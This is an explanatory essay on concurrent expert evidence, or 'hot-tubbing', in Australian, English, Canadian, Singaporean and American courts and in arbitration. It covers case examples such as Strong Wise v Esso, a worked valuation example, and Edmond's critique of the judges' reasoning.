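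The members allowed the zoos to import all eight elephants, with new conditions. Taronga had to try a softer floor in two of its four stalls, and both zoos had to install cameras and report on the elephants' welfare within a year. They could use such conditions to deal with questions the experts had been unable to answer, but a judge deciding whether a doctor's mistake caused an injury cannot order a trial period and wait for the result.

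### Keeping the discussion orderly and fair

A lively discussion among several people is difficult to transcribe, and Edmond found that anyone recording it may struggle to identify the speakers. This can matter because the judge may consult the transcript when writing the decision, and an appeal court may have little else to rely on. Rares gives the experts one microphone, and only the person holding it may speak. The Administrative Review Tribunal tells participants to address the experts by name.

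Mixing disciplines causes a more serious problem. In *Perpetual Trustees Victoria v Ford* (2008), Justice Harrison of the Supreme Court of New South Wales said that the concurrent evidence had "degenerated" into an "interdisciplinary brawl". In another case that Edmond describes, one party's expert knew little about the relevant medical specialty, and hearing the experts together did not reduce the confusion. The usual safeguard is to group experts by field, as Rares did in *Strong Wise*. The Administrative Review Tribunal considers the procedure more suitable when the experts have similar disciplines and comparable expertise.

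Experts heard in separate groups can still affect each other's evidence. Rares describes a dispute over the value of an easement, a right to use someone else's land. One of the valuers changed his evidence after experts from another field agreed on new evidence about development costs, and the lawyers had to cross-examine further. A judge can make this less likely by hearing first from the experts whose findings the others will use.

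One side may also have more experts than the other. If three experts give the same opinion and one disagrees, the majority view will probably take up more of the discussion, even if all three have made the same mistake. A party with no expert is worse off, because its lawyer has nobody to turn to after a difficult answer. The Federal Court asks the parties to consider early whether either should call more than one expert in a discipline. During the session, the judge must keep the process balanced and stop any expert from overshadowing another. This helps share out the time, but it does not provide an expert to a party that cannot afford one.

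Lawyers also need to be able to attack an expert's credibility, for example by showing that the expert exaggerated their qualifications or said the opposite in an earlier case. This is awkward in a cooperative discussion, and the other experts have no special knowledge of whether a colleague is honest, so the judge can let the lawyer question that expert individually. Rares, who was one of the barristers in the easement case, says that conventional attacks on credibility remain possible and effective. He points to an example in a training film that re-enacts the case from its transcript.

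### Questions from the judge

The judge also takes a more active part in the procedure and can appear biased as a result. If a judge presses one expert repeatedly and accepts the other's answers without question, a party may reasonably suspect that the judge has already decided. A barrister complained to Edmond that judges miss cross-examining and so "have a bit of a go" themselves.

Members of the Administrative Review Tribunal reduce the risk by identifying important factual matters before the discussion starts and inviting the parties to comment on them. The experts can also take a short break to confer about what the members have raised. A judge can put the same question to every expert and let the lawyers follow up the answers. But the judge is also responsible for keeping the session fair, so a party that objects to the judge's questions must first complain to the same judge and, if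 that fails, appeal.

Edmond noted in 2009 that appeal courts had not yet considered many aspects of concurrent evidence. The open questions included how far a judge may limit cross-examination, how similar the experts' fields must be, and what to do when a wealthy party calls several experts against an opponent with one or none.

The elephants case produced a complaint about fairness, though not about the joint sessions. After the first decision, Rares argued to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal that the zoos had failed to prove their case on matters such as flooring and should have lost. He said it was unfair to reject many of his clients' arguments and then give the zoos another chance. The tribunal disagreed. Its members said they had to reach the "correct or preferable decision" about the permits, not resolve a dispute between two sides, and could seek whatever further evidence they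 needed.

The same duty gives tribunal members good reason to question experts actively. A judge in an ordinary civil trial decides between the cases the parties choose to present, and has less freedom to seek evidence that might fill a gap in one of them. A style of questioning that suited the elephants hearing could therefore be harder to defend in a court.

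## How courts outside Australia and arbitrators have adapted the procedure

By 2013 England, Canada and Singapore had written concurrent evidence into their court rules, encouraged by Australia's experience. Some American judges use it though their rules don't mention it, and arbitrators use a version called witness conferencing. These versions differ mainly in whether a party can refuse, who asks the questions, how freely the experts can challenge each other and whether a jury is present.

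### Whether the parties can refuse

Sir Rupert Jackson, an English appeal judge, visited Australia in 2009 while reviewing the cost of civil litigation in England and Wales. Judges and lawyers in New South Wales told him that the procedure saved time and money. *Concurrent Expert Evidence* (Jackson, 2016) recalls that he first recommended only a pilot, limited to cases in which the parties, lawyers, experts and judge all consented. If the pilot went well, the rules could allow judges to order the procedure. Courts in Manchester ran the pilot, and in April 2013 judges gained the power to order it under paragraph 11 of Practice Direction 35, which supplements the English rules on expert evidence.

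Under the current version published by the Ministry of Justice, a court can direct at any stage, without the parties' consent, that experts from "like disciplines" give some or all of their evidence concurrently. Judge David Waksman, who oversaw the Manchester pilot, still thought it wise to get the parties' consent, with some prompting from the judge if necessary. A joint session depends on experts who are willing to talk and lawyers who have prepared for it, which a court order cannot guarantee.

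Canada's Federal Court can also require experts to testify as a panel without the parties' agreement. The power comes from rule 282.1 of the Government of Canada's *Federal Courts Rules* (1998), added in 2010 and still in force in June 2026. According to Pepper, of the Land and Environment Court of NSW, judges were the procedure's strongest supporters. In a 2009 patent case, Justice Gauthier said that hot-tubbing "would have been particularly useful". Justice Ian Binnie of the Supreme Court of Canada expected experts to be more measured and truthful when other experts could criticise them on the spot.

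While the change was still a proposal, Canadian Lawyer's *The hot topic of hot tubbing* reported that Canadian lawyers worried about judges ordering joint sessions against a party's will, especially if the judges also questioned the experts. The lawyers feared this would blur the line between a neutral judge and each side's advocates. The final rules partly address this concern by keeping cross-examination, but a party still cannot veto the session.

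Singapore at first required the parties' consent to concurrent evidence but later dropped the requirement. In 2011 its lower courts ran a six-month pilot of the procedure in neutral evaluations, where a neutral person gives the parties an early opinion on the strength of the case. The Supreme Court adopted it for trials in 2012, under Order 40A of its rules. The parties had to consent both to the panel and to giving up the right to submit that there was "no case to answer", a condition that Justice Kannan Ramesh of the Supreme Court of Singapore quoted in a 2023 speech, *Expert Evidence*. A defendant makes this submission to argue that the claimant's evidence is too weak to need a reply, so a defendant who hoped to use it had good reason to refuse the panel.

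Order 12 of Singapore's Rules of Court 2021, in force since April 2022, removed both conditions. According to the Singapore Courts' digest of the rules, the court may order experts to testify as a panel. If the defendant's expert does so before the defendant's other witnesses, the defendant can still argue that there is no case to answer. Ramesh confirmed that judges no longer need the parties' consent. The Singapore Courts still tell litigants on a public guidance page that all parties must agree, but the rule and Ramesh's account are better evidence of what a judge can do.

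Singapore's judges may not use this power often, because the same rules discourage parties from hiring opposing experts. Parties need the court's approval to use expert evidence, and they must agree on one common expert as far as possible. They must also agree on a single set of facts for any expert to assume, or the court will decide it. Having agreed facts removes many of the false disagreements that a joint session would have to clear up. But a common expert leaves the judge without a second opinion, which was Downes's objection to single experts in Australia.

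In the United States, the federal rules do not mention concurrent evidence, but Welch (2010), in *From Witness Box to the Hot Tub*, argues that they allow it. Rule 611 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives judges control over how and in what order witnesses testify, and Rule 614 lets judges call and question witnesses. Appeal courts have accepted questioning by judges as long as its form and tone are not prejudicial and the judge does not become "personally overinvolved". Welch's reading is plausible, and several judges have acted on the same view. But because the rules grant only general powers, lawyers have little idea what to expect, and each judge has to devise a new procedure.

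### Concurrent evidence and issue-by-issue evidence

English judges can also hear experts issue by issue, a method that is easy to confuse with concurrent evidence. On the cost of repairs, for example, the claimant's expert gives evidence and is cross-examined on that subject alone. The defendant's expert then does the same before the court moves to the next issue. Hearing the two opinions close together makes them easier for the judge to compare. But the experts still answer only the lawyers and the judge, and the first expert has already left the witness box by the time the second can point out a mistake in the first one's answer.

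The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, reviewed the reform in 2016 and used "concurrent expert evidence" to cover both hot-tubbing and issue-by-issue evidence. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the 2017 amendment to the practice direction reserved the term for hot-tubbing and recognised issue-by-issue evidence separately. An English lawyer who praised "concurrent evidence" before the amendment may therefore never have seen two experts question each other.

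Hot-tubbing did not become common across England. The New Law Journal described judges' and lawyers' experience of it as "relatively modest". In May 2016 Jackson's assistant informally surveyed judges and lawyers, mainly in construction cases. Some had received no training in the procedure, had never had a chance to use it and did not expect to use it soon. In the same month, a set of construction barristers asked its members about their experience. Of the fifteen who replied, seven spoke well of the procedure, three were hostile, four gave no opinion on its merits and one had forgotten that it existed.

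Lawyers have several reasons not to ask for concurrent evidence. Jim Delaney, a barrister whose paper Jackson discusses, objected that advocates lose control over how they present an important part of their case, though he accepted that the procedure could be "very effective" if everyone did their job properly. Waksman found that parties were also uncomfortable with it when they planned a serious attack on an expert's competence, independence or credibility. In other cases there is only one expert, because English courts prefer a single joint expert where possible. Waksman thought concurrent evidence worked particularly well in cases that were almost suitable for a single joint expert.

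Unfamiliarity is probably as important as any of these objections, since Jackson found that most of the hostile judges and lawyers had never tried the procedure. The judge also has to master the experts' reports before the session, and a busy court may not provide enough reading time.

Where judges have promoted the procedure, lawyers seem more willing to use it. Waksman wrote in 2016 that the parties usually suggested it themselves, but the courts in the pilot had spent years explaining it through seminars and mock trials. Another judge told Jackson that hot-tubbing was "the rule rather than the exception" in his court, which heard many disputes about shared walls and damage from tree roots. Many of the experts there knew each other and the judge. Justice Roth found that the procedure highlighted the differences between the experts in *Streetmap v Google* (2016), which Jackson describes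 as the first competition case to use it.

### Who asks the questions

All these court rules keep cross-examination by lawyers, but at different points in the session. Under the Government of Canada's *Competition Tribunal Rules* (2008), Canada's Competition Tribunal can require any witnesses, not only experts, to testify as a panel, and must direct how they do so. The table uses the directions the tribunal gave for one case in 2020.

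| Court | Who speaks first on an issue | Whether experts can question each other | When lawyers question them |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | The judge, who asks each expert for a view | If the judge invites them to | After the judge and experts have discussed that issue, or all of them |
| Federal Court of Canada | The experts | With the court's permission | After the panel has finished |
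| Competition Tribunal of Canada | The experts | Yes, guided by the presiding judge | After the experts and before the tribunal |
| Singapore | The experts, if the court orders it | The court can order them to comment on each other's views | Before or after the panel testifies, as the court decides |

The English wording has become more favourable to cross-examination. The 2013 version said that a full cross-examination was generally "neither necessary nor appropriate", and that lawyers should not go over ground the experts had already explored fully. The current version omits both statements and allows lawyers to test whether an expert's view is correct, ask for clarification and raise anything the discussion missed. It also says that the judge "will" start the discussion, whereas the earlier version said "may".

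After the experts have discussed an issue, an English judge can summarise their positions and ask them to confirm or correct the summary. The experts can then clear up a misunderstanding before it reaches the judgment. When experts testify separately, a judge who has misunderstood a technical point may not find out until one side appeals.

Canada's Federal Court is more cautious about letting experts question each other. Its judges can direct experts to comment on one another's views, but an expert needs permission to ask another a question. The Canadian Forum on Civil Justice says the rule is meant to ensure "the orderly presentation of evidence". Some Australian experts were reluctant to challenge a colleague even when they were free to, and having to ask permission gives such experts another reason to stay silent. The requirement probably makes little difference to a confident expert before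 a willing judge.

The Competition Tribunal went further in the Commissioner of Competition's case against the company Parrish & Heimbecker. The tribunal's chair, Gascon (2020), set out a sixteen-point procedure in *Direction to Counsel*. The lawyers and experts first had to agree on a list of issues and the order of questions, estimate the time for each issue, and tell the tribunal whether they would challenge any expert's qualifications. At the hearing, each expert would give an overview, guided by their own lawyer if necessary, and explain the main disagreements.

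The tribunal would then take the issues one at a time. Each expert would speak and could question the others in "a respectful exchange". The lawyers could then cross-examine. The tribunal's members would ask questions only after that, and the lawyers could follow up on the answers. Finally, the experts could summarise their views on the issue. The two sides would share the time as equally as possible.

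In Gascon's procedure the judge waits before questioning the experts, whereas in the English one the judge begins. A judge who waits is less likely to steer the evidence or seem to favour one side, but the lawyers may spend their cross-examination on a point that the judge has not yet understood and that an early question could have cleared up.

Singapore's public guidance describes a more formal session. Each expert gives an opinion on an issue and comments on the other's. Each side's lawyer then cross-examines the opposing expert and can re-examine their own. Both experts make closing remarks before the next issue. The judge can ask questions at any time.

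Ramesh warned that a more vocal or charismatic expert could dominate a session because the other failed to reply, regardless of whose opinion was better. One expert might also influence the other through seniority, fluency in the language or an existing professional relationship, and in extreme cases the two might exchange insults. He said the earlier rules left it to the cross-examiner to restore the balance. Singapore's chief justice, Sundaresh Menon, had argued in 2014 that the advantage to assertive experts was small compared with the procedure's virtues. Singapore's formal turns guarantee a quieter expert a chance to speak, but that expert may still not press an objection.

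### American trials with and without juries

The United States Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), began using the procedure with the parties' consent. In *Rovakat v Commissioner* (2011), the IRS alleged that international financial transactions were designed mainly to avoid tax. The evidence included more than 600 exhibits. Judge Laro sat with three experts at a table in the middle of the courtroom and discussed the main factual questions with them under oath. The lawyers could object to any testimony but did not. Laro called the discussion "highly focused, highly structured and directed by the court".

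*Crimi v Commissioner* (2013) shows more clearly how such a discussion can help the judge reach a decision. The taxpayers had sold land for less than they said it was worth and claimed the difference as a charitable deduction. A higher valuation would reduce their tax, and the IRS argued that theirs was too high. The experts had to value the land at its "highest and best use", meaning its most valuable realistic use. That depended on how far it could be developed, whether it needed cleaning up and whether an endangered species might be present.

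At the parties' request, the experts gave evidence together. According to Pepper, the essential differences between their valuations became clear immediately, and the judge wrote that the discussion "straightaway focused on the core issues in dispute". He rejected some valuations because they rested on flawed assumptions that other experts had identified during the session, so he did not have to rely on the experts' credentials or pick a number between their estimates. Cross-examination might have exposed the same assumptions, but only if a lawyer had recognised them first.

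Other American judges have introduced the procedure with little notice. In *Black Political Task Force v Galvin*, three federal judges heard two political scientists together when deciding whether new electoral districts in Massachusetts violated the rights of minority voters. One of the judges, Bruce Selya, said afterwards that the procedure helped to free experts from the lawyers' questions and "their pet theories of the case". In *Anchor Savings Bank v United States*, a dispute over damages in the Court of Federal Claims, Judge Block used a joint session to ask financial experts about the methods behind their calculations. Like Justice Rogers in New South Wales, these judges were assessing their own use of the procedure.

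Juries are the greatest obstacle to wider use of concurrent evidence in the United States. Lawyers are allowed to object to testimony before the jury hears it, but this is difficult when experts are talking freely and one can suddenly say something inadmissible. Restrictions on jurors' questions also vary from state to state, so jurors may be unable to ask the experts what they mean. Welch accepted that Australia's experience was less useful to America because Australia lacks civil juries, and his paper did not address the procedural problems of juries.

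The legal scholar Megan Yarnall proposed starting with trials without juries. She also suggested joint sessions during depositions, where witnesses answer questions under oath before the trial. The experts could then talk to each other directly and narrow the dispute without a jury hearing anything improper. When Pepper wrote in 2015, Judge Woodlock, one of the three judges in the Massachusetts case, had used concurrent evidence only in trials without juries. He would not rule out using it in a jury trial if he supervised the evidence.

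Susan Illston, a federal judge in California, had opposing experts testify "back to back" on particular difficult issues so that jurors could better remember what was in dispute. This resembles England's issue-by-issue evidence more than a joint discussion. It would be simpler to use with a jury, because the lawyers still ask the questions and can object before each answer, but the experts cannot challenge each other directly.

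### Witness conferencing in arbitration

In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private tribunal decide their dispute instead of a court, and they have more freedom to design the hearing. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb), a professional body, offers three sets of directions in CIArb's *Guidelines for Witness Conferencing in International Arbitration* (2019). In all three the witnesses take an oath or affirmation and confirm their written evidence, but different people lead the questioning:

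- **Led by the tribunal:** The experts each give a presentation. The tribunal then questions them on their listed disagreements and gives each a chance to respond to the other. Lawyers ask questions afterwards.
- **Led by the experts:** The experts set out their positions and question each other to find the reasons for their disagreement and test each view's strengths and weaknesses. The tribunal can intervene to keep order or make sure everyone has a chance to speak. It asks its own questions next, and the lawyers go last.
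- **Led by the lawyers:** Each lawyer questions the other side's experts and can invite their own expert to respond. The directions include no separate discussion among the experts.

Tribunals can also combine these methods. Letting the experts lead makes the most of their knowledge, but they must be willing and able to challenge each other. A tribunal with technical expertise may do better to lead the questioning itself. CIArb warns that party-appointed arbitrators must take particular care, since one-sided questions could make them look partial.

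Sources differ on whether a tribunal needs the parties' consent to hear experts concurrently. A practitioner writing in The Advocate says everyone must agree. CIArb says the tribunal ultimately decides procedure, subject to any agreement between the parties and any law they cannot waive. Its standard directions let a tribunal keep the option of concurrent evidence open early in a case without ruling out consecutive evidence. Even a tribunal with the power to insist would be wise to seek agreement, as Waksman advised English judges to do.

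CIArb warns that a conference may be unsuitable when a party attacks an expert's credibility. The tribunal can question that expert separately first, perhaps with the other experts out of the room, and then decide whether to hold the conference. A professional witness may also seem more persuasive beside someone who has rarely testified, so the tribunal should consider whether the less confident expert is hesitating because of inexperience rather than weak evidence. If the difference is affecting the discussion, the tribunal or the lawyers can take over from the experts.

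Cultural background and personal relationships can have similar effects. A junior expert may think it improper to contradict a senior one, and the senior expert may see no need to justify an opinion to a junior. CIArb also cautions tribunals against applying cultural stereotypes. Close friends may be reluctant to challenge each other and enemies may become hostile, so the tribunal can ask each expert privately about the relationship before deciding how to proceed.

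A video link can make the exchange harder if one expert is in the room and another is elsewhere. CIArb generally considers a conference undesirable in that situation unless time or other constraints outweigh the drawbacks. One alternative is to put all the experts together at a separate location so they can at least talk to each other normally.

Arbitrators can also use conferences for witnesses of fact, such as two managers who remember a meeting differently, though this is less common. Experts can explain a disagreement by citing their methods and professional judgment, but two people with conflicting memories may have nothing to add, and one of them may be lying. CIArb therefore recommends that an experienced tribunal lead these sessions and consider stopping them if the witnesses become hostile.

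The law firm DLA Piper (2019) says experts need more help to prepare for a conference, and warns that this help can turn into coaching. If the parties distrust each other, the experts' earlier meetings may also be "little more than window dressing" and make no real progress. The tribunal can try to intervene, but it may not discover the problem until the experts are giving evidence.

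## How an opposing expert can expose a faulty analysis

Every version of concurrent evidence puts each expert's reasoning in front of someone qualified to criticise it. Supporters say this helps the judge in four ways. The experts answer on the same assumptions. A rival can correct a mistake at once, without briefing a lawyer. An expert who expects to be corrected has less reason to be evasive. Sitting beside a colleague also weakens an expert's loyalty to the client. Judges often make these claims together, but each depends on different conditions, and a hearing can meet some without meeting the rest.

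### What each claim requires

When opposing experts work from the same assumptions, the judge can see whether they disagree about their subject or only about the facts their clients gave them. Someone has to put each side's assumptions to both experts, and their methods have to be similar enough for each to use the other's inputs. This doesn't depend much on the experts' impartiality, since even a partisan can calculate what the answer would be on the other side's facts. The judge must still determine which facts are true.

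In a joint session, an expert who notices an error can tell the judge directly, instead of relying on a lawyer to understand it and raise it. In a pharmaceutical case Rares heard, the experts disagreed about molecular structures and explained their differences on a whiteboard. Each used a different coloured marker to draw structures for comparison or add to a colleague's drawing, and a printout of the board became part of the evidence. A lawyer could hardly have done the same through questions. But to correct a mistake on the spot, the opposing expert has to know the field, find the mistake in the time available and be willing to mention it, and the judge has to follow the correction. Even an able expert may miss a faulty step among too many others, as happens with obfuscated arguments in AI debate.

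An opposing expert may deter evasion without speaking. Rares argues that letting a lawyer turn to the client's own expert "reduces the chance of the first expert obfuscating", because each expert knows that a colleague can expose a bad answer immediately and support a good one. This works only if the expert believes the rival would notice and object, and cares about the embarrassment. It affects only answers the expert knows to be weak, so it doesn't prevent mistakes the expert hasn't noticed. The effect is also hard to verify, because a transcript doesn't record the evasions that experts decided against.

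Several of the judges Edmond quotes went further, saying that the procedure makes experts less partisan. Justice Peter Heerey of the Federal Court thought this tended to happen when a witness moved out of "his party's camp" and sat next to a "(usually) respected" colleague. Downes believed that experts who confront one another are much less likely to act adversarially. McClellan noticed that they often ended up on first-name terms, and said you could feel the tension lift soon after the discussion began. Changing seats can make the evidence more accurate only if the bias comes from the client's company or pressure and fades when the expert moves away. The expert must also value the colleague's opinion, and Heerey conceded with the word "usually" that this isn't always so.

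### Shared assumptions in *Strong Wise v Esso*

On 13 December 2008 the ship APL Sydney drifted from its anchorage in a gale in Port Phillip Bay, near Melbourne. Its anchor caught an ethane pipeline on the seabed, which later ruptured and bent, according to the CML CMI Database of maritime cases. An international convention lets a shipowner cap its liability for all claims arising on one "distinct occasion". The ship's owner, Strong Wise, argued that a single cap applied because all the damage followed from the anchor's first catching the pipeline. Esso and BHP, which owned the pipeline, replied that three later uses of the ship's engine were separate occasions. The Federal Court of Australia noted that the pipeline had stayed intact for at least 35 minutes after the anchor caught it.

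The answer depended partly on what the ship and its crew had done from one minute to the next, and the records were imperfect. For example, their clocks did not all agree. To judge whether a particular engine movement damaged a pipeline, an engineer has to make assumptions about the ship's position and the pull on its anchor chain. Two engineers who make different assumptions can reach opposite conclusions even if they agree about the engineering.

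In his Federal Court of Australia judgment, Rares called the experts' joint reports "extremely useful" for identifying the real questions. In his experience, experts usually accept each other's opinions readily if they adopt each other's assumptions. Long individual reports tend to obscure this because experts use them to argue about the assumptions. Once the experts set that argument aside, they can concentrate on the points where their expertise leads them to different answers.

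The court found two distinct occasions. The first was when the anchor caught the pipeline at about 3:44 pm, and the second began at about 4:19 pm and ended with the rupture. Strong Wise therefore could not rely on a single cap. Only the judge could decide how many occasions there were, because that required finding the facts and interpreting the convention. Comparing the experts' opinions on the same assumptions showed him which facts mattered to their conclusions. The joint reports contained much of this comparison before the hearing, so a court could get part of the benefit without a joint session.

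### A worked example with two valuations

An invented dispute over the value of a business shows how much of a disagreement an opposing expert can clear up. Both experts use a standard formula:

value = yearly cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

The cash flow, C, is the money the business will produce for its owner in the coming year. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return a buyer would demand for taking the risk, and the growth rate, g, is how fast the cash flow will grow each year, indefinitely. The formula adds up what each future year's cash flow is worth today. The sum is C/(1 + r) + C(1 + g)/(1 + r)² and so on, which equals C/(r − g) as long as r is larger than g.

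Expert A, for the claimant, assumes a cash flow of $3.0m, a discount rate of 10% and growth of 4%, and values the business at $50m. Expert B, for the defendant, assumes $2.4m, 12% and 2%, and values it at $24m. A judge who reads the two reports sees a gap of $26m but may not be able to tell where it comes from.

In the joint session, B points out that A's $3.0m includes $0.6m from the sale of a disused warehouse. A's calculation treats this one-time payment as income that arrives every year and grows by 4%. A checks the accounts and agrees. The judge then asks A to recalculate, first with B's growth rate, then with B's discount rate as well.

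| A's calculation | Value | Gap from B's $24m |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures: $3.0m / (10% − 4%) | $50m | $26m |
| Without the warehouse sale: $2.4m / (10% − 4%) | $40m | $16m |
| With B's growth rate: $2.4m / (10% − 2%) | $30m | $6m |
| With B's discount rate too: $2.4m / (12% − 2%) | $24m | None |

B's correction removes the $10m of the gap that came from an error. The other $16m comes from judgments about the future. B can prove that the business sold the warehouse only once, but cannot prove in the same way that growth will be 2%. A may point to a growing market and B to a new competitor, and both may be sincere. The judge does not have to adopt one expert's whole valuation. Rares notes that courts in some disputes, including valuations, use the experts' differing views to reach their own conclusion. A judge who preferred A's discount rate and B's growth rate would value this business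 at $30m.

The order of the steps affects how important each judgment looks. The table applies B's growth rate first, which closes $10m of the gap, and then B's discount rate, which closes $6m. If the judge asks about the discount rate first, the two amounts are reversed. A lawyer who wants to make one of B's choices look extreme could therefore test that one first. The size of the error also depends on the rates, since counting the warehouse sale every year adds $10m at A's rates but only $6m at B's. It makes sense to correct the error first, because the experts can agree on that without agreeing on the rates.

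The prospect of sitting beside B might have persuaded A to leave out the warehouse if A had known about it and hoped that nobody would notice. But that prospect can't deter an oversight, so if A had overlooked the warehouse, only B's correction would have helped.

Experts can record a change of mind in their joint report. According to Rares, this happened in a dangerous-driving case that a New South Wales judge decided without a jury in 2012. The two sides' experts disagreed about how fast a vehicle had crossed the top of a dune and whether it had left the ground, and their report identified where one expert's opinion had changed.

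Real valuations can be much further apart than the invented ones. In the easement case that Rares describes, two valuers put the easement at $20m to $30m, while the other two put it at about $1m. At least one of those valuations depended on development costs that experts in another field had agreed on. A rival valuer can question how a colleague used those costs, but may be no better qualified to check them.

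### When both experts make the same mistake

Suppose that A and B both took the $2.4m cash flow from the company's accounts, but the accounts were wrong and the true figure is $1.8m. The business is then worth $1.8m / (10% − 4%), or $30m, at A's rates and $1.8m / (12% − 2%), or $18m, at B's. The right range is therefore $18m to $30m, but the judge has heard $24m to $40m. A judge who splits the difference at $32m would choose a higher value than either expert would have supported with the correct accounts.

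The experts' disagreement doesn't reveal the problem. They argue about the rates but agree on the cash flow, so the joint report lists $2.4m as an agreed figure and the lawyers have no reason to ask about it. B's successful correction could make the judge more confident in the figure, because two opposing experts have settled on it. Courts that ask the parties for a single statement of facts face the same risk, because every expert will rely on any error in it. If A and B had used different accounts, their cash flows would probably have differed and someone might have asked why.

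None of the experts in *Strong Wise* had the ship's records of its rudder orders or of the wind's speed and direction. One nautical expert called this information "absolutely necessary" for understanding, from the master's point of view, what was happening with the starboard anchor. Rares presumed that government safety investigators had taken the records. He noted in the Federal Court of Australia's judgment that nobody had applied to the court to obtain them, and called their absence "regrettable". The experts knew these records were missing, but a wrong set of accounts looks complete, so nobody looks for a better one.

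To find a mistake the experts share, a court needs someone to question what they agree on. A lawyer could cross-examine the company's bookkeeper, or the judge could ask where the agreed figure came from. The judge could also sit with an assessor, an independent specialist who advises the court. Rares traces this practice to the sixteenth century, when English judges in shipping cases began sitting with experienced mariners. More recently, Heerey appointed an assessor in an Australian patent case at the parties' expense. The judge need not follow an assessor's advice and remains responsible for the decision. An assessor who examined the company's invoices might find the true cash flow, but one who only commented on A's and B's reasoning would probably accept the same wrong figure.

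### Cases in which the experts made little progress

Edmond found that judges generally praised concurrent evidence in published decisions, but he also collected several decisions in which it had not brought the experts closer together. The judges' descriptions of these cases suggest which conditions were missing, although a handful of selected cases cannot show how often the procedure fails.

In *Jetset Properties v Eurobodalla Shire Council*, a 2007 Land and Environment Court case, the two sides' experts used different methods and data and reached different conclusions. Each side thought the other's method and data were useless. The court "detected no hint of recognition on either side" of the other's professional competence, so Heerey's claim about respected colleagues could hardly apply. Experts A and B could exchange growth rates because they used the same formula, but experts with incompatible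 methods may have no inputs to exchange. An expert who rejects a rival's whole analysis also helps the judge less than one who finds a specific mistake.

The experts in *Perpetual Trustees Victoria v Ford*, the "interdisciplinary brawl" of 2008, came from different fields. Justice Harrison said that hearing them together highlighted "the absence of any likelihood of agreement" on important issues. An expert from another discipline may be unable to tell whether an answer is wrong, evasive or just unfamiliar, and so can't reliably correct it or deter a colleague from giving it. The session did at least show the judge that more discussion was unlikely to resolve those issues.

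*Seven Network Limited v News Limited* was a much larger case about competition in sports television. Seven said that anti-competitive conduct by News, the telecommunications company Telstra and others had forced it to close C7, which made sports channels for pay television, in May 2002 (Justice Sackville, 2007). Edmond recounts that the judge encouraged the parties to use concurrent evidence, but the companies Seven was suing "strenuously resisted". One expert showed "a tendency to argue the case on behalf of Telstra" instead of keeping to her own field, even though other experts were present.

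Edmond cites the case as evidence that experts can remain partisan when they testify together, but it is a weak test because, as he acknowledges, the court made only limited use of concurrent evidence. According to Thomson Reuters, the judge decided against it for the competition experts because he considered six too many. If an expert gave most of her evidence in the traditional way, her behaviour is little evidence of how she would have acted in a full joint session.

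Other sessions were orderly but left the main question open. In *Rezk and Australian Postal Corporation*, a 2005 tribunal case that Edmond also describes, two experts gave different diagnoses and neither changed his. Hearing them together clarified some elements of each diagnosis, but the tribunal still had to choose between them. The judge in the valuation dispute is in a similar position after A has corrected the cash flow.

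### Edmond's objection to an idealised picture of science

Edmond mainly criticises the reasons judges give for the procedure. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms of science: scientists should judge claims by the same standards whoever makes them (universalism), share their findings (which Merton called communism), put knowledge ahead of personal gain (disinterestedness) and test claims before accepting them (organized skepticism). Edmond argues that Australian reformers unknowingly relied on a similar picture when they assumed that experts would behave like disinterested scientists if the court moved the lawyers aside and put the experts together.

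The ideal is older than Merton. In 1859 the chemist Robert Angus Smith complained that a scientist who gives evidence becomes "a barrister who knows science". Smith thought a true man of science "loves whatever nature says, in a most disinterested manner". Rares quotes Smith in a footnote about the early reformers, who proposed that an assessor examine the experts and report to the judge.

Later research suggests that scientists often don't follow norms like Merton's. In a study from the early 1970s that Edmond cites, Ian Mitroff found that NASA scientists routinely broke such norms for principled reasons, which he called "counter-norms". Some of the most eminent were secretive, resented criticism and held on to favourite theories despite contrary evidence. Other scientists did not necessarily consider their work unreliable. Leading medical journals have technically skilled staff, but they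 do not trust scrutiny by peers to deal with bias. They require authors to disclose conflicts of interest and commercial sponsors, and to register clinical trials in advance. Edmond doubts that a judge can achieve more by seating two experts side by side.

His argument about how parties select experts is stronger, because it does not depend on how scientists behave in laboratories. Parties often choose experts whose existing views or methods help their case. The defendant in the valuation dispute may have hired B because B is always cautious about growth. B sincerely believes in the 2% figure and would give it to any client, so sitting beside A gives B no reason to change it.

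Edmond also points out that opposing experts in traditional trials often sat in court, heard each other's evidence, and read the reports and transcripts. He asks whether it is realistic to expect them to behave differently after "effectively moving them a few yards" and letting them reply in the same session instead of a day or a week later.

Mitroff studied researchers defending their own theories, and a doctor or valuer in a courtroom may respond differently to a colleague's presence. Neither Edmond nor the judges he criticised had measured the effect of joint sessions on bias. He shows that their explanation is doubtful, but not that the procedure has no effect. He also thinks partisanship may not be a particularly serious problem in most civil cases. If so, a procedure that does little to reduce it could still be worthwhile for other reasons.

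### The judges' replies

In 2010, Rares answered several critics, including Geoffrey Davies, a former judge of Queensland's Court of Appeal. Davies had predicted that lawyers would audition experts for the joint session and suggest how to answer questions. He feared that the judge could be left with two convincing opinions that the session had not shaken. Rares replied that lawyers could coach an expert just as easily before a traditional hearing. Jessel had complained about auditions more than a century earlier. This is a fair defence against the charge that concurrent evidence created the problem, but it does not suggest that concurrent evidence solves it.

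Rares also argued that experts value their reputations and take their codes of conduct seriously. His main evidence was the joint reports, in which experts often agree on a critical issue even though this defeats one party's case on that point. He concluded that experts keep their independence and see past their clients' different instructions. These concessions are evidence against the view that a hired expert will never give ground. But once experts answer on the same assumptions, they may find that they never disagreed. An expert can easily accept that a rival's conclusion follows from the rival's facts and still be just as loyal to the client.

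Rares addressed two points from Edmond's 2008 article. Edmond had warned that judges run joint sessions differently, and that experts who praise the procedure may be influenced by the judge's power over them. Rares called the first a legitimate concern, though he thought it also applied to ordinary cross-examination, and he agreed that experts' praise called for some caution. In his reply, he did not discuss Merton's norms or the problem of experts whom parties choose for their sincere beliefs.

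In 2010 Rares suspected that concurrent evidence might not help in patent cases that consist entirely of conflicts within a field. He repeated the doubt in a later article for the consultancy Oxera, but added that he had so far found the procedure "of great assistance" in such cases. This is one judge's impression, but it suggests that a joint session can be useful even when the experts are unlikely to agree.

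### Which claims survive

Edmond's objection does not affect the benefit of having both experts answer on the same assumptions. If A applies B's growth rate and discount rate to a cash flow of $2.4m, the result is $24m regardless of what A thinks of B or owes the client. The judge must ask clear questions and the experts must use compatible methods, but the experts don't have to be disinterested.

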